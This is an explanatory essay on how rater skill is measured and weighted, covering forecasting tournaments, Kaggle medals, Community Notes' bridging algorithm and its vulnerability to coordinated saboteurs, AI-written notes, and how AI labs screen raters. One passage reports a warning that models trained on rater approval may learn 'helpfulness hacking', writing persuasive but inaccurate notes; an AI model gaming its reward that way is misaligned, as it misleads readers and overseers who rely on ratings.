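Comparisons between people are fairest when everyone answers the same questions. In the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. The second figure understates how much the experts differed in skill, because someone whose ranges are often too high and equally often too low can have the same average as someone whose ranges are right. But the finding suggests that experts tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

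Forecasting tournaments follow people for longer. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to predict world events for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the rankings had been pure luck. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's standing and the next was about 0.65.

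A year-to-year correlation of 0.65 is strong evidence of lasting skill, but it leaves more than half of the variation in next year's results unexplained. A forecaster who finished two standard deviations above average would on average finish about 1.3 above it the next year. Superforecasters also worked in teams with one another, which may have helped them keep performing well. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that selecting a small group of proven forecasters improves accuracy across different systems for collecting predictions, so the benefit does not depend on one tournament's format.

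### Medals that go out of date

The data-science platform Kaggle gives medals to people who do well in its competitions, which score entrants' predictions against hidden answers. In *Stranded Credentials*, Yao (2026) examined 444,698 entries by 197,561 people to test how well those medals predict later results.

How well a medal predicted later results depended mostly on its age. Before ChatGPT's release, someone with one medal from the past year finished about 10 to 12 percentile points higher than someone with none. Medals more than a year old predicted little. When Yao used medals of every age to predict results, those from the past year accounted for 99% of what the medals could explain before ChatGPT and 95% afterwards. People may have lost skill or interest, or the tasks may have changed, but we can't tell which from the data.

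Kaggle also gives people tiers, such as Master and Grandmaster, based on the total number of medals they have won. A tier starts as a track record but becomes a credential, because it counts old and new medals equally and never falls. For about a quarter of recent entries by people with a tier, every medal behind that tier was more than a year old.

Yao built an index that weights each medal by its age and the type of competition. Yao set the weights using results from before ChatGPT, then tested them on competitions from 2023 to 2025. The index explained 5.3% of the variation in results within a competition, about 13% more than the 4.7% explained by the lifetime tier, but both measures left roughly 95% of the variation unexplained.

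Even a weak predictor can be useful for choosing people from a large pool. When Yao used the tiers to select 10% of entrants in each competition, 31.8% of those selected finished in the top tenth, compared with 13.9% under random selection. The figure for the index was 29.5%, although the people it selected had slightly better results on average. When Yao widened the selection to 25%, the index did better on both measures. A developer looking for a few exceptional raters might therefore learn something from lifetime honours, while one choosing a large group should pay more attention to recent work.

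Giving old results less weight does not necessarily improve predictions. Kaggle publishes a points ranking in which a result loses half its value in about a year, and this ranking explained 4.4% of the variation, no better than the tier. When Yao applied the tier rules to only the past year's medals, the figure fell to 3.9%, perhaps because so few people won enough medals in a year to reach the higher tiers. A developer would have to test how quickly its own raters' scores go out of date.

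### How raters change with practice

Raters may also improve, which would make their early scores a poor guide to their future ratings. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who labelled conversations for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

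The second time, they spent 5.9 minutes on each conversation instead of 6.6 and were more confident in their answers. On average, they kept only 65% of their labels for each technique. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose slightly from 0.38 to 0.41, while among the others it stayed at about 0.29.

More confidence and speed don't prove that the labels were better, and there was no answer key to check them against. Markiewicz and colleagues therefore gave language models either the early or the late labels as examples and tested the models on the conversations from the middle period. With 30 examples, the overlap between the models' labels and the raters' labels rose from 0.521 with early examples to 0.536 with late ones. This small gain may reflect better judgement, or the late examples may have matched habits the raters developed during the main work, since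 the test labels came from the same 25 people.

Even a change in a rater's habits matters to a developer. Raters may still be learning the instructions when they are scored in their first week, so it makes sense to check them again after they have practised.

### What a two-minute test can tell

In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) tried two short screening tests on ten trained university researchers and students and ten crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). Each person used a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen for one minute and the pitch of a sound for another. They then used the wheel to rate how engaging 30 video game clips were.

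The tests correctly predicted whether 16 of the 20 people would be reliable raters. But all ten crowdworkers failed both the tests and the main task, so they account for ten of the 16 correct predictions. The tests were right about only six of the ten trained raters. Selecting raters by these tests would have rejected three reliable people and accepted one unreliable person.

In this experiment, a credential would have worked better. Accepting everyone with training and rejecting all the crowdworkers would have been right 19 times out of 20. Training may not be the reason, though, because the trained group worked in a laboratory with good equipment and the crowdworkers used their own. Barthet and colleagues judged reliability on the game clips by agreement with other members of the same group, because nobody can establish exactly how engaging a clip is. The brightness and pitch tests can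 detect broken headphones or inattention, but they provide little evidence of whether someone understands engagement.

### Judging people without a record

Without an answer key, a developer can use agreement between raters instead, as Dawid and Skene's method does. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) found that people whose decisions were more similar to everyone else's tended to be more accurate. They tested this on diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, geopolitical forecasts and general-knowledge questions.

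The explanation is simple for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a rater is right with probability *p*, the others are right with average probability *m*, and they all make their errors independently. The rater will agree with another person, on average, this often:

$$\text{agreement}=(1-m)+p\,(2m-1)$$

If the others are right 70% of the time, a 90% rater agrees with them on 66% of questions and a 60% rater on 54%. Accurate people tend to agree with each other because they arrive at the same right answers, while inaccurate people have fewer wrong answers in common. But if the others are right only 40% of the time, the 90% rater agrees with them on 42% of questions and the 60% rater on 48%. The better rater now looks worse because most people share the wrong answer.

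The same pool of raters may do well on ordinary questions and badly on those that require specialist knowledge, so a developer who screens raters by similarity needs at least a few checked answers for each kind of question.

A developer also can't use similarity to judge someone who has never rated anything. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais tested the effect of giving people without a track record a first chance. She hired 952 randomly chosen applicants for data-entry jobs on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, and posted public evaluations of their work, some brief and others more detailed.

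Newcomers who got one of these jobs were more likely to find work afterwards than those who didn't, and they earned more. Pallais chose the workers at random, so the difference can't be due to better applicants getting the jobs. More detailed evaluations also improved workers' later prospects. Some people had been missing out on work because they had no record, and other employers were willing to hire them once they had one.

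Pallais argues that employers hire too few newcomers because the first employer pays to find out how good a worker is, and other employers can then use that information for free. A developer with a stable pool of raters has more reason to try newcomers because it will benefit from what it learns about them. Pallais's experiment measured employment and pay, not whether the newcomers did better work than the people they replaced, so the developer would still have to check their ratings.

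## What happened when Community Notes tied influence to past ratings

Community Notes, X's programme of user-written notes on misleading posts, is a large system that ties raters' influence to their past ratings. It offers a rare chance to study this because it publishes its scoring code and releases its notes, ratings and data on raters every day, so outsiders can rerun the calculations. The case is also directly relevant to AI training, because AI models now write many of the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind the programme trained some of those models on its ratings.

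When the programme began in January 2021, a note appeared under a post if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. One political side could therefore get a note shown if enough of its members rated it helpful. On 28 February 2022 the platform switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

### How the system scores a note

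Raters mark a note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). The algorithm treats rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as a sum:

$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u\,g_n$$

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *h* is the rater's leniency, and *i* is the note's helpfulness. In the last term, *f* is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints running from one camp to the other, and *g* is the note's slant on the same scale. When *f* and *g* have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note. The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings, so the scale reflects whatever most divides raters, which is often but not always politics.

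X shows a note if its score, *i*, is at least 0.40 and the note isn't too slanted. Notes with a clearly negative score are labeled "Not Helpful", and the rest stay at "Needs More Ratings".

The algorithm looks for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on *i* is five times the penalty on *g*, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. The algorithm therefore credits a note's popularity to its slant whenever it can. Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and they belong to two camps with *f* at 1 and −1. If we hold those values fixed and apply the penalties, ten ratings produce these scores:

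| Ratings | Share who say Helpful | Note's score (*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Helpful from one camp | 100% | 0.13 |
| Nine Helpful from one camp, one Not Helpful from the other | 90% | 0.29 |
| Five Helpful from each camp | 100% | 0.79 |

Only the last note would appear, although all three would have passed the old majority rule.

### How the system scores a rater

The algorithm scores the notes once, uses the results to grade the raters, and then scores the notes again without the raters who did badly. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the programme's documentation, gives the formula for the grade:

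$$\text{rater helpfulness} = \frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

In this formula, *t* is the number of valid ratings a person has made, and *s* is the number that matched the note's final status. The letter *h*, which earlier stood for leniency, is now the number of times the person rated a note helpful that other raters clearly marked as harassment or abuse. A rater needs a score of at least 0.66 and at least ten ratings to stay included. Someone with 14 matches in 20 valid ratings scores 0.70 and meets both requirements. Rating a single harassing note as helpful would lower that score to 0.20.

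In this form of consensus scoring, raters above the cutoff count fully in the second round and the rest are excluded. Raters who also write notes have to pass two further tests based on how others rated their notes.

A rating counts toward a rater's score only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first became Helpful or Not Helpful. Otherwise people could build a perfect record by rating old notes whose status they already knew, though they can still try to guess the result. Notes that the crowd never settles, which stay at "Needs More Ratings," don't affect anyone's score.

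The system has become more complicated since that page was written, but Truong and colleagues, who worked with the code published in June 2025, still describe a requirement that two thirds of a rater's ratings match the consensus. They ran the code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, some of them saboteurs who tended to rate down notes that were good enough to be shown. When there were few saboteurs, the requirement filtered out most of them. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they shifted the consensus that the filter measured them against, so it stopped working and no good notes were shown.

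In simulations, saboteurs who attacked only notes with one slant could keep nearly all of them from appearing, without affecting other notes, once they made up about 20% of raters. As little as 5% was enough when the other raters were polarised or rated mostly their own side's notes. The simulated saboteurs knew every note's true quality, which real ones would have to guess, so a real attack may need more of them. But the attack works because consensus scoring is circular, and better-informed honest raters would not change that.

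### The rule of September 2022

In September 2022 the programme began using raters' records in a second way, through a score called Rating Impact. The score rises when a rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and new members must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers can lose that ability if at least three of their last five notes end up Not Helpful.

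In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues argue that this rule led people to conform. They reran the platform's algorithm on the public ratings for every week from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. They call the larger camp the majority and the smaller one the minority.

The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its remaining members moved closer to the centre. Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. These people rated less predictably along the lines of the two camps afterwards. The match between a person's viewpoint and a note's slant (*f* times *g*) had a correlation of 0.792 with the person's rating before the change and 0.525 after it.

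Attention also moved away from contentious subjects such as national politics and the war in Ukraine, whose share of the posts that received notes fell by 3.4 percentage points. The chance that a post's first note would end up Helpful rose from about 6% to 13% on controversial topics, but from 6% to 20% on others. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 points relative to other raters, with a margin of error from about 1 to 14 points. Minority raters didn't rate fewer notes overall, so they seem to have switched subjects rather than lost interest.

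Alimohammadi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a rater reports a weighted average of their own opinion and the consensus they expect. Someone who privately rates a note 0.9, expects a consensus of 0.3, and puts two thirds of the weight on their own view will report 0.7. If people put less weight on their own views when a note is controversial, the algorithm's estimates of helpfulness stay wrong however many ratings it collects, and the minority looks smaller than it is. The model shows that conformity could produce the pattern in the data, though other things could too.

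### Whether the rule caused the change

The rule applied to everyone, so there was no untreated group for comparison, and much else changed in the same months. The programme began showing notes to all American users in October and expanded ahead of the US midterm elections in November. Elon Musk bought Twitter, as X was then called, at the end of October. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the platform also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the time of the new rule. That could have raised the success rate of uncontroversial notes more than that of controversial ones, even if people rated notes as before.

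Ratings had also been growing less polarised for months. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, measured how sharply the estimated positions of 4,367 participants split into two clusters between July 2021 and September 2022. The split began to weaken in March 2022, just after the bridging algorithm replaced the majority rule. This study is also observational, so it can't prove that the algorithm caused the decline. Even so, a simple comparison of the months before and after October 2022 may pick up a decline that was already under way.

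Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address this with a test that allows for a trend on each side of 1 October, and they still find a small, sudden drop in polarisation at that date. But the test uses only 18 weekly figures, which are far from independent because each one reuses all the earlier ratings. Any other change made at about that time could also explain a sudden drop.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also compare people who joined before October with those who joined between October and January. Over those months, the earlier members moved towards the majority while the newer ones hardly moved. They take this as a sign that the earlier members adapted to the change. But the newer members were under the same rule and had even more reason to please the majority, since they still had to earn the right to write notes. Yet about half of them had positions on the minority side. Perhaps they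 had rated too few notes for the algorithm to place them accurately, or perhaps the rule put less pressure on people than the theory implies.

The algorithm's predictions also got worse, with squared error on the following week's ratings rising by 76%. Alimohammadi and colleagues count this as further evidence of strategic behaviour. But ratings should have become easier to predict if people were moving towards a shared expectation, unless their guesses about the consensus were very noisy. A large influx of new raters and topics seems at least as likely an explanation. The influx might also explain part of the fall from 0.792 to 0.525, because the algorithm can fit a small number of past ratings very closely.

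The results for controversial topics depend partly on how the researchers sorted the notes. Their main classifier left out 64% of notes, and it agreed with either of two AI classifiers on only about 11% of the notes that both had sorted. The researchers also counted arguments over the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial. But the gap between the two kinds of topic widened under all three classifiers, and also when the researchers ignored topics and counted notes with a strong slant as controversial.

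The data therefore show that ratings became less partisan in late 2022 and that controversial notes fell behind, but they are weak evidence that the rule caused either change. Before September, agreement with the consensus had probably already affected whose ratings counted, since the documentation for the rater score has separate provisions for notes written before and after 18 May 2022. To isolate the effect of Rating Impact, the platform would have had to introduce it for a random half of its raters.

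It's also unclear whether the change was bad. Alimohammadi and colleagues see a loss of independent judgement, but a minority rater who stops voting for their own side may have become fairer. Finding out would require judging the quality of the notes. Bertani and colleagues tried this for the earlier switch to bridging by asking ten outsiders to assess 160 notes. Notes from after the switch scored higher on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

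### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

After the filter has removed the raters who fall below the cutoff, the basic algorithm lets everyone else influence a note's score equally, apart from differences in viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose to give each rater a weight, *ρ*, for how strongly their ratings respond to a note's quality:

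$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + \rho_u\,i_n + f_u\,g_n$$

To estimate *ρ*, the method first subtracts the general tendency, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint from each rating. Call what is left *d*. It then checks whether *d* is high on notes with high scores and low on notes with low ones:

$$\rho_u = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_n d_{un}\,i_n + \lambda}{\sum_n i_n^2 + \lambda}\right)$$

The constant *λ* keeps each rater's weight near 1 until there is enough evidence to move it. With the settings Goyal and colleagues chose, *λ* is about 2.2. A rater who has judged 20 notes, half with a score of 0.5 and half with −0.5, gets a weight of 1 if *d* always equals the note's score. If *d* has nothing to do with the score, because the rater follows a party line or clicks at random, the weight is about 0.30, and after 200 such notes it falls to 0.04. The method then recalculates the notes' scores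 with the new weights and repeats the process several times.

Goyal and colleagues tried this on 45 million ratings of notes on political posts, made by 412,381 people in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most raters' weights stayed close to 1. The bottom 1% of raters had less than about half the normal influence, and the top 1% had at least 1.45 times as much.

To see whether the differences were more than luck, the researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves and measured in each half how strongly the person responded to quality. The two measurements correlated at 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for those with at least 500. The overall correlation was 0.41 and barely changed after they adjusted for viewpoint. Raters therefore differ in a consistent way, though it takes hundreds of ratings to measure an individual well. Both halves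 cover the same months, so the test doesn't show whether someone who did well in May would still do well in October.

The new weights also let the system reach a stable score sooner. To match the accuracy that the standard algorithm reached with 20 ratings per note, the weighted version needed about 27% fewer ratings. It needed 26% fewer at 40 ratings, 30% fewer at 80 and 40% fewer at 160. Accuracy here means closeness to the score that the same algorithm gave the note later, once most of its ratings were in. As Goyal and colleagues point out, a method that settled quickly on the wrong answer would do just as well on this test. They also used only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, which leaves out the many notes that get fewer.

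They generated artificial ratings to check accuracy against a known truth. The weighted method's squared error was 26% lower than the standard algorithm's when 30% of the artificial raters ignored quality, and 6% lower when none did. Every rater in this test either responded to quality normally or not at all, which is the kind of difference *ρ* can detect, but real raters may go wrong in ways it can't detect.

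### Simulated attacks

Goyal and colleagues then corrupted some of the real data. In one experiment, they replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters so that a third voted by viewpoint alone, a third voted at random, and a third always voted Helpful. A randomly chosen honest rater had a higher weight than a randomly chosen simulated attacker about 96% of the time. The attackers still kept around half the normal influence, because the method discourages weights far from 1.

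A coordinated attack was harder to resist. The researchers formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters and had each group vote down highly rated notes from the other camp. The weighted method reduced the damage, measured as the squared change in the notes' scores, by 8% to 39% compared with the standard algorithm. It could not do much more because the attackers were experienced raters whose records were built on many other notes, so attacking a few dozen hardly affected those records.

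A patient attacker could exploit this by rating honestly for months and then using the influence gained on a few targets. Goyal and colleagues suggest letting old ratings count for less. They also concede that a large enough group could shift the notes' scores, and so change the standard used to set every rater's weight. The platform's own filter failed this way in simulations by Truong and colleagues.

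The weight has the same problem with people who are right before anyone else. An expert who spots an error that most raters miss will at first seem to be a poor judge of quality. Goyal and colleagues expect such a person to gain weight once later ratings agree with them. But if most raters never recognize these errors, the expert's record gets worse each time they catch one.

### Whether to reward predictable raters

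Alimohammadi and colleagues want to avoid this dependence on the consensus. They suggest weighting raters by how stable their ratings are, using the gap between each rating and the one the algorithm predicts for that person:

$$w_u = \frac{1}{\text{average of } (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2}$$

Iterative filtering uses a similar weight, but bases it on a rater's distance from the consensus. Here the prediction already accounts for the rater's viewpoint and leniency, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight. Raters whose judgements are inconsistent lose influence whatever their viewpoint.

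On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's ratings better than the platform's algorithm did. The average error was 5.7% lower and the median error 28% lower.

Goyal and colleagues considered a very similar weighting and rejected it. When they calculated the weights for their raters, people with more extreme viewpoints got much higher weights. Strict partisans and people who always click Helpful are easy to predict. Thoughtful people who don't fit neatly on a single scale are harder to predict, so the method gives them less influence.

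Part of the problem is that most ratings are either 0 or 1, so anyone whose verdict is uncertain beforehand will look unstable, even if the algorithm's predictions are well calibrated. Suppose it predicts 0.9 for a partisan on friendly notes and 0.1 on hostile ones, and the partisan votes as expected nine times out of ten. The average squared gap between prediction and rating is 0.09, which gives a weight of 11. If it predicts 0.7 for a moderate who says Helpful seven times out of ten, the prediction is equally well calibrated, but the average squared gap is 0.21 and the weight is 4.8.

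The two results can both be true, because the researchers measured different things. Alimohammadi and colleagues measured how well the weighted algorithm predicted ratings but did not report which raters gained influence. Goyal and colleagues examined which raters gained influence but did not rerun the algorithm with those weights to see how the notes were affected. A method that gives most of the weight to predictable raters might well predict ratings better, since many of the ratings come from them. That would also fit the large improvement in the median error and the small one in the average, though other explanations are possible.

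The data differed too. Goyal and colleagues used only notes on political posts from an election season, when partisans were probably most predictable, and they also adjusted the weights for how hard each note was to predict. Alimohammadi and colleagues used notes from an earlier period that were not limited to politics. The link with extreme viewpoints could be weaker in their data, which they could easily check.

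The dispute rests on two different assumptions about why raters differ. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights are the best possible if everyone reports honestly, responds equally to a note's quality, and differs only in how much random error they add. Under that assumption, a small gap is a sign of a careful rater. Goyal and colleagues assume that everyone has the same amount of random error but some people respond to quality more than others. Their split-half test is good evidence that the response to quality varies. Random error probably varies too, and the test doesn't rule that out.

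For a developer, the objection to stability weights seems more serious, because they would encourage raters to gain influence by always voting along party lines. Goyal and colleagues' weights were almost unrelated to how extreme a person was (correlation −0.075), but they reward agreement with the cross-party consensus, so they bring back some of the pressure to conform that worried Alimohammadi and colleagues. Neither team compared its scores for real notes with an outside standard, such as professional fact-checkers' verdicts. Developers would learn more about which raters deserve extra weight from a few hundred such verdicts than from further tests of how well each method predicts ratings.

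### New raters who look neutral

Newcomers tend to have too little influence under consensus scoring, but bridging can give them too much. The penalty on large values keeps a new rater's estimated position close to zero until there is evidence to move it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the algorithm therefore treats the rater as neutral and gives their approval especially heavy weight, because it can't attribute that approval to viewpoint.

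In the earlier example, ten Helpful ratings from one camp gave a note a score of 0.13. An eleventh from a known member of the same camp would not change the score. But if the eleventh came from a secret ally whom the algorithm still placed at zero, and the algorithm scored the note without revising that estimate, the score would jump to 0.70 and the note would appear. A Helpful rating from a real opponent would have raised the score only slightly more, to 0.77.

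The ten-rating requirement limits this effect but may not remove it. If a committed partisan's first ten ratings are all of notes with almost no slant (*g* at 0.05), those ratings reveal little about their views, and the algorithm would place them at about 0.45 instead of 1. Their approval would still lift the note to 0.55. The danger is smaller if the algorithm re-estimates everyone's position together with the note's score, because it can then infer from the newcomer's approval of the note that they belong to the camp.

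New raters also need a starting quality weight. Goyal and colleagues start everyone at 1, so newcomers have normal influence until they show that they don't deserve it. Newcomers could instead start at 0 and have to earn influence. In the earlier example, a perfect rater would then reach a weight of about 0.70 after 20 notes and 0.96 after 200. Goyal and colleagues expect this to make the system harder to manipulate but slower to score new notes. It would also reduce the harm from people who only seem neutral, because their approval would count for little until they had a record.

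### Training AI systems on the ratings

In 2025 researchers from several universities and the Community Notes team proposed using the ratings to train AI models to write notes, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback (Li, De and colleagues, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft and combine the predictions into an expected value of *i*. Training would favour drafts with high expected values. To earn a high reward, a draft would have to please people in both camps, whereas ordinary training on human ratings can highly reward an answer that pleases most raters.

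Li and colleagues warned that a model trained this way might settle on bland notes that offend nobody. It might also learn "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that persuade raters without being accurate. They suggested also rewarding some novelty and giving raters AI tools to check a note's claims.

The programme opened to AI writers in September 2025, and human raters still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the largest of these writers, the Community Writer. It includes a version of the Grok language model trained further on what raters had found helpful. Another component, trained on the same kind of data, predicts whether a draft will succeed and rejects those that probably won't. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using only 22% of raters' ratings.

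These figures show that the system is good at predicting what raters will approve, but they don't measure whether its notes are accurate. Approval and accuracy probably go together to a large extent. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before anyone had trained a model to maximize the score.

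An independent test was less favorable to AI writers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that 13% of one AI writer's notes became Helpful and 1% became Not Helpful, compared with 18% and 4% of human notes. The AI notes tended to arrive later and get fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score, so the comparison is weak evidence of which notes were better written.

Training extends the influence of the raters who pass the filter. Their ratings set the status of past notes, and the models learn from that status which notes to write and which to discard. Later raters never see the discarded drafts, so they can't overrule the prediction. The Community Writer also withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three or four ratings, which gives the first raters a lot of power. Miller and colleagues defend this as a way to save volunteers' time, and it does save a lot.

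Mistakes can also become permanent. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), the system locks a note's status after two weeks without a change. If the crowd was wrong and the truth comes out a month later, the wrong status stays in the data, where it is used to train the next model and counts against the raters who disagreed with it.

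## How AI developers choose, grade and dismiss raters

AI companies reveal much less about their raters than Community Notes does. Most of the public evidence comes from a few technical papers, surveys of how researchers label data, and journalists' interviews with raters, often after the raters have lost their jobs. Each paper is a company's own account of one project. The surveys cover only what researchers chose to report, mainly about academic datasets. Journalists cover commercial work that the other sources miss, but they rely heavily on what raters tell them.

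### Two methods from 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of their rating projects in 2022, and they had chosen their raters in very different ways.

OpenAI assessed people who applied to be raters for InstructGPT on four criteria, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Applicants marked which texts were sensitive, such as toxic, sexual or political ones, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared both with their own judgements. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven. Finally, applicants listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used these lists to build a team that could collectively cover many groups.

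The company looked for at least 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of six on the third. It treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement.

A 75% cutoff is demanding for rankings. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If the InstructGPT comparisons were similarly hard, a typical researcher might have narrowly missed the cutoff when tested against a colleague. Luck also matters in a short test. Suppose applicants judge 50 pairs and must match the researchers on at least 38. Someone who would match them 80% of the time in the long run has a 19% chance of failing, and someone who would match them 70% of the time has a 22% chance of passing.

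The screened raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without testing agreed on 77.3%. The lower agreement doesn't show that screening made the ratings worse, since selecting for sensitivity to different groups of people may have given OpenAI a more varied team. Both sets of raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the screening probably made little difference to that overall result.

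Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the AI would be better judges of its answers. They also found it easier to read samples of the raters' conversations than to check their ratings.

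The company started with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who held "master" status, which Amazon gives to people with strong records on earlier tasks. About 20 of the most prolific workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed those workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, then made a list of workers to keep. They hired others on the freelance site Upwork after a similarly light check, and banned a few people for very poor work.

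Anthropic left out comparisons in which the rater had only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a rater's influence depended mostly on how many comparisons they made. If 20 people supplied 80% of the data, each had about 4% of the total influence on average, however good their judgement was. Raters who worked faster gained more influence without needing a credential or a record of accurate ratings.

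Anthropic later found that its researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time, which it considered poor. The task may explain part of the disagreement, since raters chose their own topics and sometimes compared two answers from the same model. The ratings were still useful, since reward models trained on them did much better than ordinary language models on a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

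Errors that raters share do not cancel out, however. Anthropic's raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The company had told them that lying was unhelpful but did not expect them to check many facts. A few gold items with dead links would have exposed this problem, which choosing raters for their writing would not do.

OpenAI's screening suited raters whose job was, in Coyne's terms, to extend the developer's judgement. Anthropic largely let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so their disagreement with the researchers is less clearly a failure. Neither company tried both methods on the same task, so we don't know which would have produced the better model.

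### What researchers report

Later guides to AI training describe agreement as a standard criterion for choosing raters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says developers screen people by their agreement with one another and with experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says raters are supposed to be suitably educated and have excellent English. It also describes how researchers pick the people with the highest agreement as "super raters".

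*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) shows how common each method is, which these guides do not. It covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about 300 of which used human labour. Of the papers that used human labour, 26% admitted raters based on past work, usually by requiring a certain number of completed tasks and a high acceptance rate. Fewer used a qualification test (18%) or trained their raters (18%). Once work had begun, 9% checked raters with gold items and 13% removed people who repeatedly did poor work.

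An acceptance rate is a track record from other tasks and other employers. Klie and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Kummerfeld that found no clear relation between these filters and the quality of the work. The filters also push newcomers to accept many badly paid tasks to build up their numbers. Kummerfeld instead recommends paid qualification tests, which measure the relevant skill directly.

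Researchers rarely weight raters by their accuracy. Klie and colleagues found only two papers that used Dawid and Skene's method, while 34% of the labelling projects took a majority vote and 46% did not clearly explain how they combined labels. The true figures may be higher because some researchers probably left out details, but the sample also favours popular datasets from leading conferences, where standards may be better than average.

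Kunilovskaya and colleagues show in their audit how practice has changed since 2018.

| Share of labelling tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters came from crowdsourcing | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Raters came from another specified group, such as students or hired experts | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Raters had a high level of expertise | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| Raters received training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
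| Researchers filtered labels or raters afterwards | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| Researchers weighted votes by reliability or expertise | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The use of highly expert raters nearly doubled, but much of that increase came from a change in the tasks. The share of tasks that needed only general knowledge fell from 58.5% in the earlier period to 32.2% in the later one. Among the other tasks, the share using highly expert raters rose from 46% to 55%. Researchers seem to have moved towards harder questions and, to a lesser extent, become more likely to use experts for them.

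These percentages are rough because a language model extracted them from the papers, and in a test, it matched the human answer key on level of expertise only 53% of the time. Random mistakes would usually hide a trend rather than create one, so the shift is probably real.

Among tasks that used crowdworkers, the share that reported screening them rose from about half to around two thirds. As a share of all tasks, screening of crowdworkers fell from 24.3% to 17.9%, but only because crowdsourcing became less common. Weighted voting remained rare, with five cases in the whole audit. Most published projects thus decide whose judgement counts when they recruit raters, and give equal votes to those they admit.

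### The demand for specialists

Google's contractors also moved towards credentials. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that in 2023 the contractors began building a team of "super raters" for the company's AI products. The team included writers, teachers and people from creative fields, many of them employed through the contractor GlobalLogic. LatestLY reports that many needed a master's degree or PhD to qualify. In the research survey, by contrast, people earned the title "super rater" through high agreement.

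Google's raters were originally told to skip questions that required expertise they lacked. Android Authority, following a report by TechCrunch, says the policy changed so that raters had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Google replied that it wanted feedback on many aspects of an answer, not just its content.

That is reasonable if the developer keeps the ratings separate. A historian can judge whether an answer about heart disease is clear. But if the developer trains the reward model on the historian's overall preference as a single comparison, the title "super rater" gives the historian authority on a subject the degree did not cover.

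Elon Musk's company xAI turned to specialists more abruptly. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the company had dismissed about 500 generalist raters, whom it called AI tutors, after testing staff at short notice. xAI said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

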